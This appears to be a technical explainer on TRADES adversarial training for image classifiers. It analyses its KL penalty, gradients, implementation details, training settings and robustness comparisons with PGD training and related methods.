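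Whenever a perturbation changes the predicted class, the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.693), for any number of classes. Suppose the prediction changes from class i to class j, so that p<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>j</sub> and p′<sub>i</sub> ≤ p′<sub>j</sub>. Every class k except j has a perturbed probability of at most 1/2, so −ln p′<sub>k</sub> is at least ln 2. Classes i and j together contribute at least as much as they would if p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> were both replaced by their average. That amount is (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>) × (−ln √(p′<sub>i</sub>p′<sub>j</sub>)), and the square root is at most 1/2. The sum over all classes is therefore at least ln 2. Multiplying the cross-entropy by 1/ln 2, about 1.44, gives a penalty of at least 1 for every image whose predicted class changes.

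KL divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the label flips. For example, if the natural prediction is (0.51, 0.49) and the perturbed one is (0.49, 0.51), the KL divergence is only 0.02 × ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.0008, while the cross-entropy is 0.694. For the KL penalty to count this image as one full error, β would have to be 1,250. A closer tie would require a larger β, so no finite β makes the penalty an upper bound on the boundary error.

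The natural term partly compensates for this. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on the natural image has a cross-entropy of 0.673 there. Whenever a perturbation flips a correct prediction, the two terms at β = 1 add up to at least 0.41. The total is lowest when the true class has probability 0.78 on the natural image and 0.5 on the perturbed image, tied with one other class. A misclassified natural image has a loss of at least 0.693. So with an exact inner maximum, robust error is at most about 2.4 times the average TRADES loss at β = 1, and 1.6 times at β = 6. The complete loss therefore still bounds the robust error, but with different constants from those in Theorem 3.1.

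### Ties and consistency

Researchers studying consistency have traced a related failure to scores near zero, like those in the striped example. Meunier and colleagues consider a point where both classes are equally likely, so a score of α gives an average loss of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). They prove that a loss of the form φ(yf(x′)) can be calibrated under attack only if α = 0 does not minimise this average.

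A convex loss never meets this condition, because its value at zero is at most the average of its values at α and −α. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), meets it because that average is 1 at α = 0 and 1/2 at α = ρ. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves a quantitative bound on excess robust error for this loss. But the loss is 1 for every wrong prediction, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't use it to correct the error.

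Calibration alone doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* proves that without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of this margin-based kind is consistent for linear classifiers. The proof places points on a disk and flips some labels with unequal probabilities, so the surrogate leads to a classifier far from the most robust one. This refuted a consistency claim in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*.

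*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) constructs a multi-class loss closer in shape to TRADES. The loss uses the gap between the true class's score and each wrong class's score. It equals a natural loss, such as cross-entropy on scores divided by ρ, plus ν times the largest possible change in the list of gaps, measured as a Euclidean distance. In the near tie between 0.51 and 0.49, the gap moves from 0.04 to −0.04. With ν = ρ = 1, the total is 0.673 + 0.080 = 0.753, which is above ln 2, whereas TRADES at β = 1 gives 0.674, which is below it.

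The theorem for this loss bounds the excess robust error within a family of classifiers. The bound depends on the gap between this loss and the minimum of a different, smaller loss, so minimising this loss may not bring the bound to zero. The derivation also requires ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ for n classes, which means ν ≥ 3 for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 1, but the experiments used ν = 1. The loss still improved on TRADES by at least 0.6 percentage points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with three network sizes. These results support using the loss for training, but they do not show that the theorem explains the improvement. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) includes the same family of losses and also reports higher robustness than TRADES.

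### The direction of the KL term

The released code computes KL(p‖p′), where p is the natural prediction and p′ is the perturbed one. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes log-probabilities as its input and probabilities as its target, and it weights each term in the sum by the target probability. The TRADES code passes the perturbed prediction as the input and the natural one as the target, so the function call lists them in the opposite order from the mathematical notation. A user's port of the search loop, in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, passes them in the same order, as does the version in Torchattacks, a library of attacks.

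Published formulas are less uniform. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, write KL(p‖p′), as in the code. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *$\ell_{\infty}$-Robustness and Beyond*, write the penalty as a cross-entropy with the perturbed prediction first. They always put the prediction before its target, so the natural prediction is again the target. Read the same way, the formula of Zhang and colleagues would make the perturbed prediction the target, which is the reverse of their code. They add that one can exchange the two predictions.

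The direction of the KL divergence matters most when an attack succeeds by a wide margin. For example, suppose p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p′ = (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), with the true class first. Under KL(p‖p′), the gradient on the true class's perturbed score is −0.69, so gradient descent raises that score strongly. Under KL(p′‖p), the gradient is only −0.055, because it is multiplied by the class's perturbed probability of 0.01.

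Averaging can also change the loss without any visible error. PyTorch's default reduction for this function, "mean", divides by the number of classes as well as the number of images, while the TRADES code sums over the classes and divides only by the batch size. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, code that keeps the default and sets β = 6 effectively trains with β = 0.6. With 100 classes, it effectively trains with β = 0.06. The attack is unaffected because it uses only the sign of each gradient.

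### A worked loss and its gradients

Take p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), again with the true class first. The attack has changed the prediction to class 2. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.392, −0.183 and 0, which add up to 0.208. The loss is therefore 0.565 at β = 1 and 1.608 at β = 6.

Dolatabadi and colleagues obtain the gradient of the TRADES loss by holding the perturbed image fixed and differentiating both predictions with respect to the weights. The gradients with respect to the scores come from the softmax derivative, ∂p<sub>k</sub>/∂z<sub>j</sub> = p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>) if k = j and −p<sub>k</sub>p<sub>j</sub> otherwise. Applying it to the two terms of the loss gives

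$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j}=p_j-y_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j}=p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_j}{p'_j}-\mathrm{KL}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j}=p'_j-p_j$$

where y<sub>j</sub> is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the example:

| Gradient | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, natural scores | −0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
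| KL, natural scores | 0.246 | −0.225 | −0.021 |
| KL, perturbed scores | −0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient. On the perturbed image, the penalty raises the true class's score and lowers class 2's, as intended. On the natural image, it lowers the true class's score, because it also pulls the natural prediction towards the perturbed one. The total gradient on the true class's natural score is −0.3 + 0.246β, which is zero at β = 1.22. Above that value, the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy and the score falls. The true class's probability also depends on the other two scores, and it starts to fall at β = 1.16.

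This threshold varies from image to image. If the perturbation only moved the prediction to (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), the true class's natural score would fall only above β = 6.4. A network also cannot change the two sets of scores independently, because the same weights produce both. If an update moved both sets by equal amounts, the gradient on the true class would be the sum of the column, −0.3 − 0.054β. This is negative at every β, so the update would raise the true class's scores. How far natural confidence falls depends on how separately the network can adjust its outputs on two nearly identical images.

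PGD adversarial training would have a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.916 on the same perturbed image, compared with 0.565 for TRADES at β = 1. The difference, 0.351, is ln(p<sub>y</sub>/p′<sub>y</sub>) − KL, the bracketed term in the gradient for the true class. Wu and colleagues prove that with two classes the TRADES loss at β = 1 never exceeds the PGD loss on images where the perturbation lowers the probability of the true class, and they conclude that TRADES is easier to optimise. The gradient formula shows that the penalty also lowers natural confidence on those images.

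Lower confidence can reduce the penalty without making the network more robust. Halving all the scores in the example changes p to (0.523, 0.279, 0.198) and p′ to (0.382, 0.427, 0.191). The predicted classes stay the same, so the attack still succeeds.

| | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Natural cross-entropy | 0.357 | 0.648 |
| KL(p‖p′) | 0.208 | 0.052 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.565 | 0.701 |
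| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.608 | 0.963 |
| Cross-entropy between p and p′ | 1.010 | 1.068 |

At β = 6, halving the scores lowers the loss by 40% without improving accuracy or robustness, but at β = 1 it raises the loss. With cross-entropy as the penalty, halving the scores would raise the loss at any β, because both terms would increase. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for two classes. If two networks make the same predictions, the one with higher entropy has the lower KL penalty when the perturbation flips a correct prediction. When the perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, the result also requires p − p′ to be the same for both networks. Wu and colleagues regard high entropy as an advantage because it makes the penalty easier to optimise.

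### Detaching the natural prediction

Detaching a value means treating it as a constant when computing gradients. Detaching the natural prediction does not change the result of the search for the perturbation, because the search differentiates only with respect to the perturbed pixels. Torchattacks computes the natural prediction once and detaches it, while the forum port recomputes it at every step.

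In the weight update, detaching changes the training. The TRADES code leaves the natural prediction attached, so the penalty moves both predictions. Detaching it removes the middle row of the gradient table, leaving cross-entropy alone to act on the natual scores. A single gradient step of size 0.1 on the scores at β = 6 shows the difference:

| | Natural prediction | Perturbed prediction | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
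| Before the step | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.208 |
| Natural prediction attached | 0.657, 0.237, 0.106 | 0.481, 0.419, 0.100 | 0.076 |
| Natural prediction detached | 0.710, 0.193, 0.097 | 0.481, 0.419, 0.100 | 0.124 |

Either way, the true class is again the top prediction on this perturbed image. The attached version reduces the divergence further, but it also lowers confidence on the natural image.

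Detaching has a disadvantage on misclassified images. Suppose the two predictions are swapped, so that the network gives the true class 0.4 on the natural image and 0.7 on the perturbed one. The penalty then lowers the true class's score on the perturbed image, with a gradient of 0.3. If the natural prediction is attached, the penalty also raises the true class's score on the natural image, with a gradient of −0.318. Detaching removes this helpful gradient, so only the harmful one remains.

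If the natural prediction is detached, KL and cross-entropy are also interchangeable as penalties, because they differ only by the entropy H(p), which is then constant. If it is attached, their gradients can have opposite signs. In the original example, the gradient on the true class's natural score is 0.246 with KL and −0.066 with cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy penalty would raise natural confidence in the true class.

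### KL divergence as a squared error plus a cross-entropy

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, showed that KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two more familiar losses. One is a weighted squared error between score gaps, and the other is a cross-entropy with the natural prediction as a soft label, meaning a list of probabilities in place of a single class. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give the full proof. Write m<sub>jk</sub> = z<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>k</sub> for the gap between two natural scores, n<sub>jk</sub> = z′<sub>j</sub> − z′<sub>k</sub> for the same gap on the perturbed image, and a bar for a detached value. The equivalent loss is

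$$\frac14\sum_j\sum_k \overline{p_jp_k}\,\big(m_{jk}-\overline{n_{jk}}\big)^2\;-\;\sum_j\overline{p_j}\,\ln p'_j$$

The proof differentiates this expression and compares the result with the gradients of KL:

1. The perturbed scores affect only the cross-entropy, since the squared error contains them in detached form. The gradient is p′<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>, as for KL.
2. The natural scores affect only the squared error. Each pair of classes appears twice in the double sum, and differentiating the square gives another factor of two, which together cancel the 1/4. The gradient is Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>k</sub>(m<sub>jk</sub> − n<sub>jk</sub>).
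3. A gap between scores equals a gap between log-probabilities, so m<sub>jk</sub> − n<sub>jk</sub> = ln(p<sub>j</sub>/p′<sub>j</sub>) − ln(p<sub>k</sub>/p′<sub>k</sub>). Averaging over k with weights p<sub>k</sub> turns the last term into KL. The result is p<sub>j</sub>(ln(p<sub>j</sub>/p′<sub>j</sub>) − KL), which again matches.

In the worked example, the attack shrinks the gap between the true class and class 2 by 1.476, and this change has weight 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It shrinks the gap between the true class and class 3 by 0.560, with weight 0.07. The gradient on the true class's natural score is therefore 0.14 × 1.476 + 0.07 × 0.560 = 0.246, as in the gradient table.

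The new expression has the same gradients as KL but different values. In the example, it equals 1.18, while KL is 0.208. The program has to recompute the detached quantities at every step. Cui and colleagues compared training with the two forms on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The KL version reached 62.87% natural accuracy and 30.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the decomposed version reached 62.54% and 30.20%.

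In the decomposition, detaching removes the entire squared error. That term is weak when the natural prediction is confident. If the prediction is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the weight for the first two classes is 0.0098, about a fourteenth of its value in the example, so an equal change in the score gap has much less effect on the natural scores. Cui and colleagues change these weights to build new losses.

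### Adversarial logit pairing and virtual adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the two images, but it compares their scores, or logits, instead of their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues write its training loss as

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p',y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\frac1\lambda\,\|z-z'\|_2$$

with α between 0 and 1. The perturbed image comes from an ordinary attack on the label's cross-entropy, whereas TRADES searches for the image that maximises its own penalty. The perturbed image also has a direct label term here, so a prediction that is stable but wrong costs more than it does in TRADES.

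In the notes accompanying their code, Zhang and colleagues say the loss in the second term should be classification-calibrated, unlike the Euclidean distance in logit pairing. But their proof requires a penalty of at least 1 whenever the prediction changes, and neither the KL divergence in their code nor the Euclidean distance guarantees this. When the scores move from (0.02, −0.02) to (−0.02, 0.02), the prediction changes, but the Euclidean distance is only 0.057 and the KL divergence only 0.0008.

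For small perturbations, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the score changes, weighted by p. In the near tie, the changes are −0.04 and 0.04, so the variance is 0.0016 and half of it is 0.0008. Adding a constant to every perturbed score changes neither the probabilities nor this variance, but it can change the Euclidean distance. For example, if the original and perturbed scores were identical, adding 1 to all three perturbed scores would leave the KL penalty at 0 but raise the Euclidean distance from 0 to 1.73.

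Virtual adversarial training, which predates TRADES, is closer to it. It also penalises the KL divergence between the predictions on a natural image and a perturbed copy, without using the label. The usual version limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation and finds its direction as follows:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Move the image a small distance in that direction and compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the change.
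3. Take the direction of this gradient as the new direction, and repeat step 2 if desired. One round is common.
4. Scale the direction to the full budget and compute the penalty there.

This works because KL divergence is approximately quadratic near the natural image. Each round multiplies the direction by the matrix of second derivatives, which turns it towards the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Virtual adversarial training treats the natural prediction as a constant in the weight update too. TRADES would have the same penalty if it detached the natural prediction, used a Euclidean budget and replaced PGD with this search.

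| Method | What the search maximises | What the penalty compares | Penalty changes the natural prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Cross-entropy with the label | No separate penalty | – |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Cross-entropy with the label | Scores | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | KL(p‖p′), approximately | Probabilities | No |
| TRADES, released code | KL(p‖p′) | Probabilities | Yes |

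Searching for the worst perturbation matters as much as comparing the predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that keeps predictions stable under random Gaussian noise, without this search. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.64% natural accuracy, but PGD-20 reduced its accuracy to 0.15%.

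## Generating the perturbed images and running the training

The TRADES training loop that Zhang and colleagues publish differs from an ordinary one in a single line, which calls their function *trades_loss* instead of cross-entropy. The function generates a perturbed copy of every image in the batch and returns the two-term loss. The optimiser then updates the weights as usual.

### One training step

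```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    put batch normalisation in evaluation mode
    p  = softmax(model(x)), held constant
    x' = x + 0.001 * Gaussian noise
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of KL(p || softmax(model(x'))) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + step * sign(g)
        clip x' to [x - eps, x + eps], then to [0, 1]
    put batch normalisation back in training mode
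    loss = CE(model(x), y) + beta * KL(softmax(model(x)) || softmax(model(x')))
    update the weights using the gradient of loss, with x' held constant
```

The noise is necessary because the search can't start from the unperturbed image. At x′ = x, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient with respect to the perturbed scores, p′ − p, is also zero. The gradient on every pixel is therefore zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, all K steps would leave the image unchanged. The penalty would stay at zero, and the run would become ordinary training without any error message.

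Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The resulting gradient is tiny, but the update uses only its sign, so each pixel still moves by a full step. PGD adversarial training doesn't have this problem because its gradient with respect to the scores is p′ − y, which is zero only if the network is already certain of the right class.

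In the original CIFAR-10 settings, each step moves a pixel value by 0.007, or about 1.8 levels on the 0–255 scale. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 0.031 on the fifth step, and the other five steps can move pixels back if their gradient has changed sign.

Zhang and colleagues expected a more exhaustive search to give a better defence. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks and found no significant improvement from using more than ten steps in the search. They also warn that using fewer than seven often produces a network whose gradients mislead the attack.

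### Original and current settings

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list ε = 0.031, a step of 0.007, K = 10, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. For their main MNIST network, they used ε = 0.3, a step of 0.01 and K = 40. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the released code stops CIFAR-10 training after 76 epochs, one epoch after a cut in the learning rate, a detail that turned out to matter a great deal.

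The attack settings have hardly changed since. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, runs its TRADES baseline with ten PGD steps on the KL term and β = 6. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten steps, with β = 5 and a smaller perturbation budget. The rest of the training setup has changed more. The middle column of the table describes the strongest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images.

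| | Zhang and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues | Mouton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10 | WRN-70-16 | WRN-16-8 |
| ε | 0.031 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Activation function | ReLU | Swish | Swish |
| Learning rate | One cut, at epoch 75 | Two tenfold cuts | Cosine curve |
| Weight averaging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | No | No | Yes |
| Network kept | Last epoch | Best on validation images | Best on attacked validation images |

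Swish is a smooth alternative to ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero between layers. Switching to Swish raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' PGD-trained baseline by 0.8 percentage points. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly from 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Pang and colleagues found that moderate smoothing raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 48.51% to 49.24%.

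The optimiser matters more than either. Most recipes use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one. When Pang and colleagues replaced it with Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 44.04%.

### The cost of the search

A forward pass computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. The counts for K = 10 are as follows.

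| | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 11 | 11 |
| TRADES, natural prediction computed once per search | 13 | 12 |
| TRADES, natural prediction recomputed at each step | 22 | 12 |

The weight update in TRADES takes two forward and two backward passes, because the loss uses both the natural and the perturbed images. An efficient implementation therefore needs about 12 times as many passes as ordinary training and 14% more than PGD adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues similarly remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues took about 90 minutes to train a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD adversarial training on 32 Google TPU v3 cores.

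Faster methods exist, but they produce less robust models. Pang and colleagues tested two of them on WRN-34-10. FastAT uses a single-step attack, and FreeAT reuses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The best AutoAttack accuracies for FastAT and FreeAT were 44.50% and 45.91%, compared with 52.19% for ten-step PGD training with similar settings. Part of the gap may come from shorter training, since the fast runs lasted 15 and 24 epochs and the PGD run lasted 110.

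### Attacking the KL term or the cross-entropy

The weight update works with any perturbed image, so the search doesn't have to maximise the KL term. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with several combinations of search objective and training loss, then tested the trained models against two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and a third, targeted attack.

| Training loss | Search maximises | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
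|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| PGD adversarial training | KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 51.91% |

Using the cross-entropy search instead of the KL search improved both accuracies of TRADES, by 0.27 and 0.85 points. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, the KL search did better, with 59.45% robust accuracy compared with 58.98% for the cross-entropy search. Neither result is strong evidence for one search over the other, because each TRADES figure comes from the better of two runs, and robust accuracy varied between runs of the PGD baseline with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

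The two searches differ mainly on images the network misclassifies. If the network is confident and right, p is close to y, so the two gradients, p′ − p and p′ − y, are almost equal. Suppose instead that there are two classes and the network gives the true one a probability of only 0.1. A perturbation that raises this to 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.37, while one that lowers it to 0.01 has a divergence of 0.14. The KL search therefore tends to push such an image towards its correct class, and the penalty then strengthens the wrong prediction. The cross-entropy search always pushes images away from the correct class. This may be why it did slightly better on CIFAR-10 alone, where more of the images are hard to classify, but Gowal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

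They also tried a search that maximises the margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the true class. With TRADES, this search gave 51.28% robust accuracy, the lowest of the three.

### Batch normalisation and weight decay

Batch normalisation rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch and also uses them to update a running average. In evaluation mode, it uses the running average without changing it. Zhang and colleagues run the attack in evaluation mode, while Mądry and colleagues use training mode. Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode. In training mode, every step of the attack adds the statistics of partly perturbed images to the running average that the network later uses on test images.

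Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. The TRADES code sets it to 2×10⁻⁴, while 5×10⁻⁴ is common elsewhere in deep learning. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10 at ε = 8/255 with both values.

| Weight decay | Batch normalisation during attack | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ | Training mode | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | Evaluation mode | 85.17% | 51.54% |
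| 5×10⁻⁴ | Training mode | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | Evaluation mode | 85.48% | 53.80% |

Evaluation mode raises natural accuracy by about one point and has little effect on robust accuracy. The higher weight decay raises robust accuracy by two to three points, and by almost four on the wider WRN-34-20. With the higher weight decay alone, TRADES, a method from 2019, passed the best published results on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time.

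Checking natural accuracy won't reveal a poor choice of weight decay. In PGD adversarial training, weight decays of 1×10⁻⁴, 2×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴ gave AutoAttack accuracies of 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19%, but natural accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14%. Models trained with the lower weight decays also learned faster at first and overfitted sooner. To test whether this explained the difference, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, and the highest weight decay still gave the most robust model.

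### Learning rate and weight averaging

The learning rate scales each weight update. Most CIFAR-10 recipes start at 0.1 and divide it by ten once or twice near the end. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that none of the several smoother schedules they tried for PGD training reached as high a peak in robust accuracy as a single sudden cut. Gowal and colleagues preferred a cosine schedule only when they had extra images and a network larger than WRN-28-10. Pang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference.

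Weight averaging is cheap and more useful. After each update, the program moves a second set of weights θ′ slightly towards the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The final network uses only the averaged weights, θ′. Gowal and colleagues used τ = 0.995 per 1,024 training images, so weights from 200 updates ago still count about 37% as much as the latest ones. In PGD training without extra images, the best averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, slightly more than the 1.11 points gained by switching from PGD training to TRADES. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

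### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced in 2020, also changes how the weights move. It applies the idea of a worst-case perturbation to the network's weights as well as to the image:

1. Find the perturbed images as usual.
2. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the training loss, with a limit for each layer proportional to the size of its weights.
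3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and use that gradient for the update.

The method favours weights in a flat region of the loss, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With TRADES, the extra gradient adds two forward and two backward passes to the efficient version's 25 passes per batch, an increase of 16%.

Independent evidence supports this aim. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared four measures that might predict the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Two measured the size of the weights, one how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, and one how flat the loss is as the weights change. Flatness was the most reliable predictor. The other three could give better values to networks trained on meaningless labels than to networks trained on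 real ones.

### Cross-entropy comes first

Dong and colleagues also measured the size of each TRADES term's gradient with respect to the weights. The KL gradient was much smaller than the cross-entropy gradient in the first epochs and larger later on. This is expected from the formulas. An untrained network gives almost the same prediction for every image, so p′ is close to p and the KL gradient is close to zero. On ten classes, the cross-entropy starts at about ln 10 = 2.3 and has a large gradient. TRADES therefore begins much like ordinary training, and the KL term has more influence once the network's predictions differ between images.

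The effect is clearest on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where a network can only memorise. TRADES at β = 6 still fitted nearly 100% of the training images under attack, while PGD adversarial training failed to learn. Larger networks, weaker attacks, and different optimisers and learning rates didn't help. PGD adversarial training succeeded at ε = 1/255 but failed at 2/255 and above. In the first 25 epochs of the TRADES run, natural accuracy on the training images began to rise while robust accuracy did not.

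Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Suppose that moving an image by a distance d changes the gradient of its cross-entropy by at most K·d, where K is now a constant of the network. They prove that when the weights change, the gradient of the PGD loss can change by up to 2εK more than the gradient of the natural cross-entropy does. The bound for TRADES is similar but contains a different constant, so the bounds don't show which method has the more stable gradient. In their measurements, the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly than the PGD gradient. When they trained with a mixture that began as natural cross-entropy and gradually became the PGD loss, the network did learn the random labels.

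Real labels are easier to fit, and both methods train well on them at the usual perturbation budget. The methods differ again at a budget of 64/255, where PGD training fails but TRADES still reaches about 50% accuracy on the training images.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that training for longer can lower robust test accuracy in adversarial training, whereas it rarely lowers test accuracy in ordinary deep learning. Robust test accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust training accuracy continues to rise. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy with PGD training peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. When they ran the TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

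Robust accuracy can be much higher on training images than on test images. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES, weight decay and the usual random crops and flips, and it had 97.28% robust accuracy on its training images and 49.16% on test images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test images would leak information into the result, so Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images instead. On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that was best on the test set. None of the other remedies they tried did better on its own. Full training ended at 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and at 55.2% with stronger weight decay.

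Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to overconfident labels. Some images lie so close to another class that a confident label is wrong for their perturbed copies, and late in training the network memorises these labels. Their evidence is that overfitting disappears when ε is small and that the same images tend to be hard for separately trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

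Their remedy keeps a running average of the network's past predictions on each image and penalises new predictions that differ from it. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training from 46.73% to 48.77%, close to the 48.86% that plain TRADES reached at its best epoch.

### How much of the lead over PGD training remains

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES under PGD-20 and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, a lead of almost ten points. But the TRADES run stopped one epoch after its learning-rate cut, near its peak robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues ran PGD training without early stopping. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early too, it reached 57.7% under the same attack. They also tested with their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, and PGD training scored 56.8%, ahead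 of the released TRADES network at 55.0%.

The comparison is also flawed because Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, while the TRADES network used 2×10⁻⁴. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, TRADES leads when both methods use the same weight decay, but with training-mode batch normalisation, PGD training at the higher setting (52.19%) beats TRADES at the lower one (50.94%). Three groups have since trained both methods under matched conditions with early stopping and tested them with AutoAttack or a similar set of attacks.

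| | Network | PGD training: natural, robust | TRADES: natural, robust | TRADES lead in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 84.85%, 50.80% | 82.74%, 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.76%, 47.85% | 81.34%, 48.86% | 1.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.38%, 51.93% | 85.48%, 53.80% | 1.9 |

TRADES therefore keeps a lead of one to two points in robust accuracy, but its natural accuracy is about two points lower. Even this may overstate its advantage. Gowal and colleagues also ran PGD training with a larger perturbation budget of 9.6/255 and tested the model at the usual 8/255. It reached 51.81% robust accuracy, a tenth of a point below TRADES, and 83.60% natural accuracy, almost a point above. Changing β would also change the accuracies of TRADES, so a fair comparison needs the full trade-off curve for each method.

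TRADES has a clearer advantage when training runs too long. After 200 epochs, Dong and colleagues' networks scored 46.73% with TRADES and 41.62% with PGD training. A likely reason is that the network's own prediction is a softer target for the perturbed image than the full label.

### Stopping the attack early

One can also stop the search for each perturbed image early, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* calls friendly adversarial training. The search runs until the network misclassifies the perturbed image, then takes τ more steps, where τ is now a whole number, usually between 0 and 3. If the network never misclassifies the image, the search runs for all K steps. The reasoning is that the strongest perturbations push images far into the regions of other classes, where fitting them damages natural accuracy.

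The rule also applies to TRADES. With τ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies gets no steps, so its penalty is close to zero. This removes most of the double counting in Theorem 3.1. The search also takes less computation, especially early in training, when one or two steps are enough to make the network misclassify an image. The number of steps rises as the network becomes more robust. The paper reports these results on WRN-34-10 and takes the plain TRADES figures from Zhang and colleagues.

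| | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| Friendly version, ε = 8/255 | 89.94% | 49.70% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Friendly version, ε = 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
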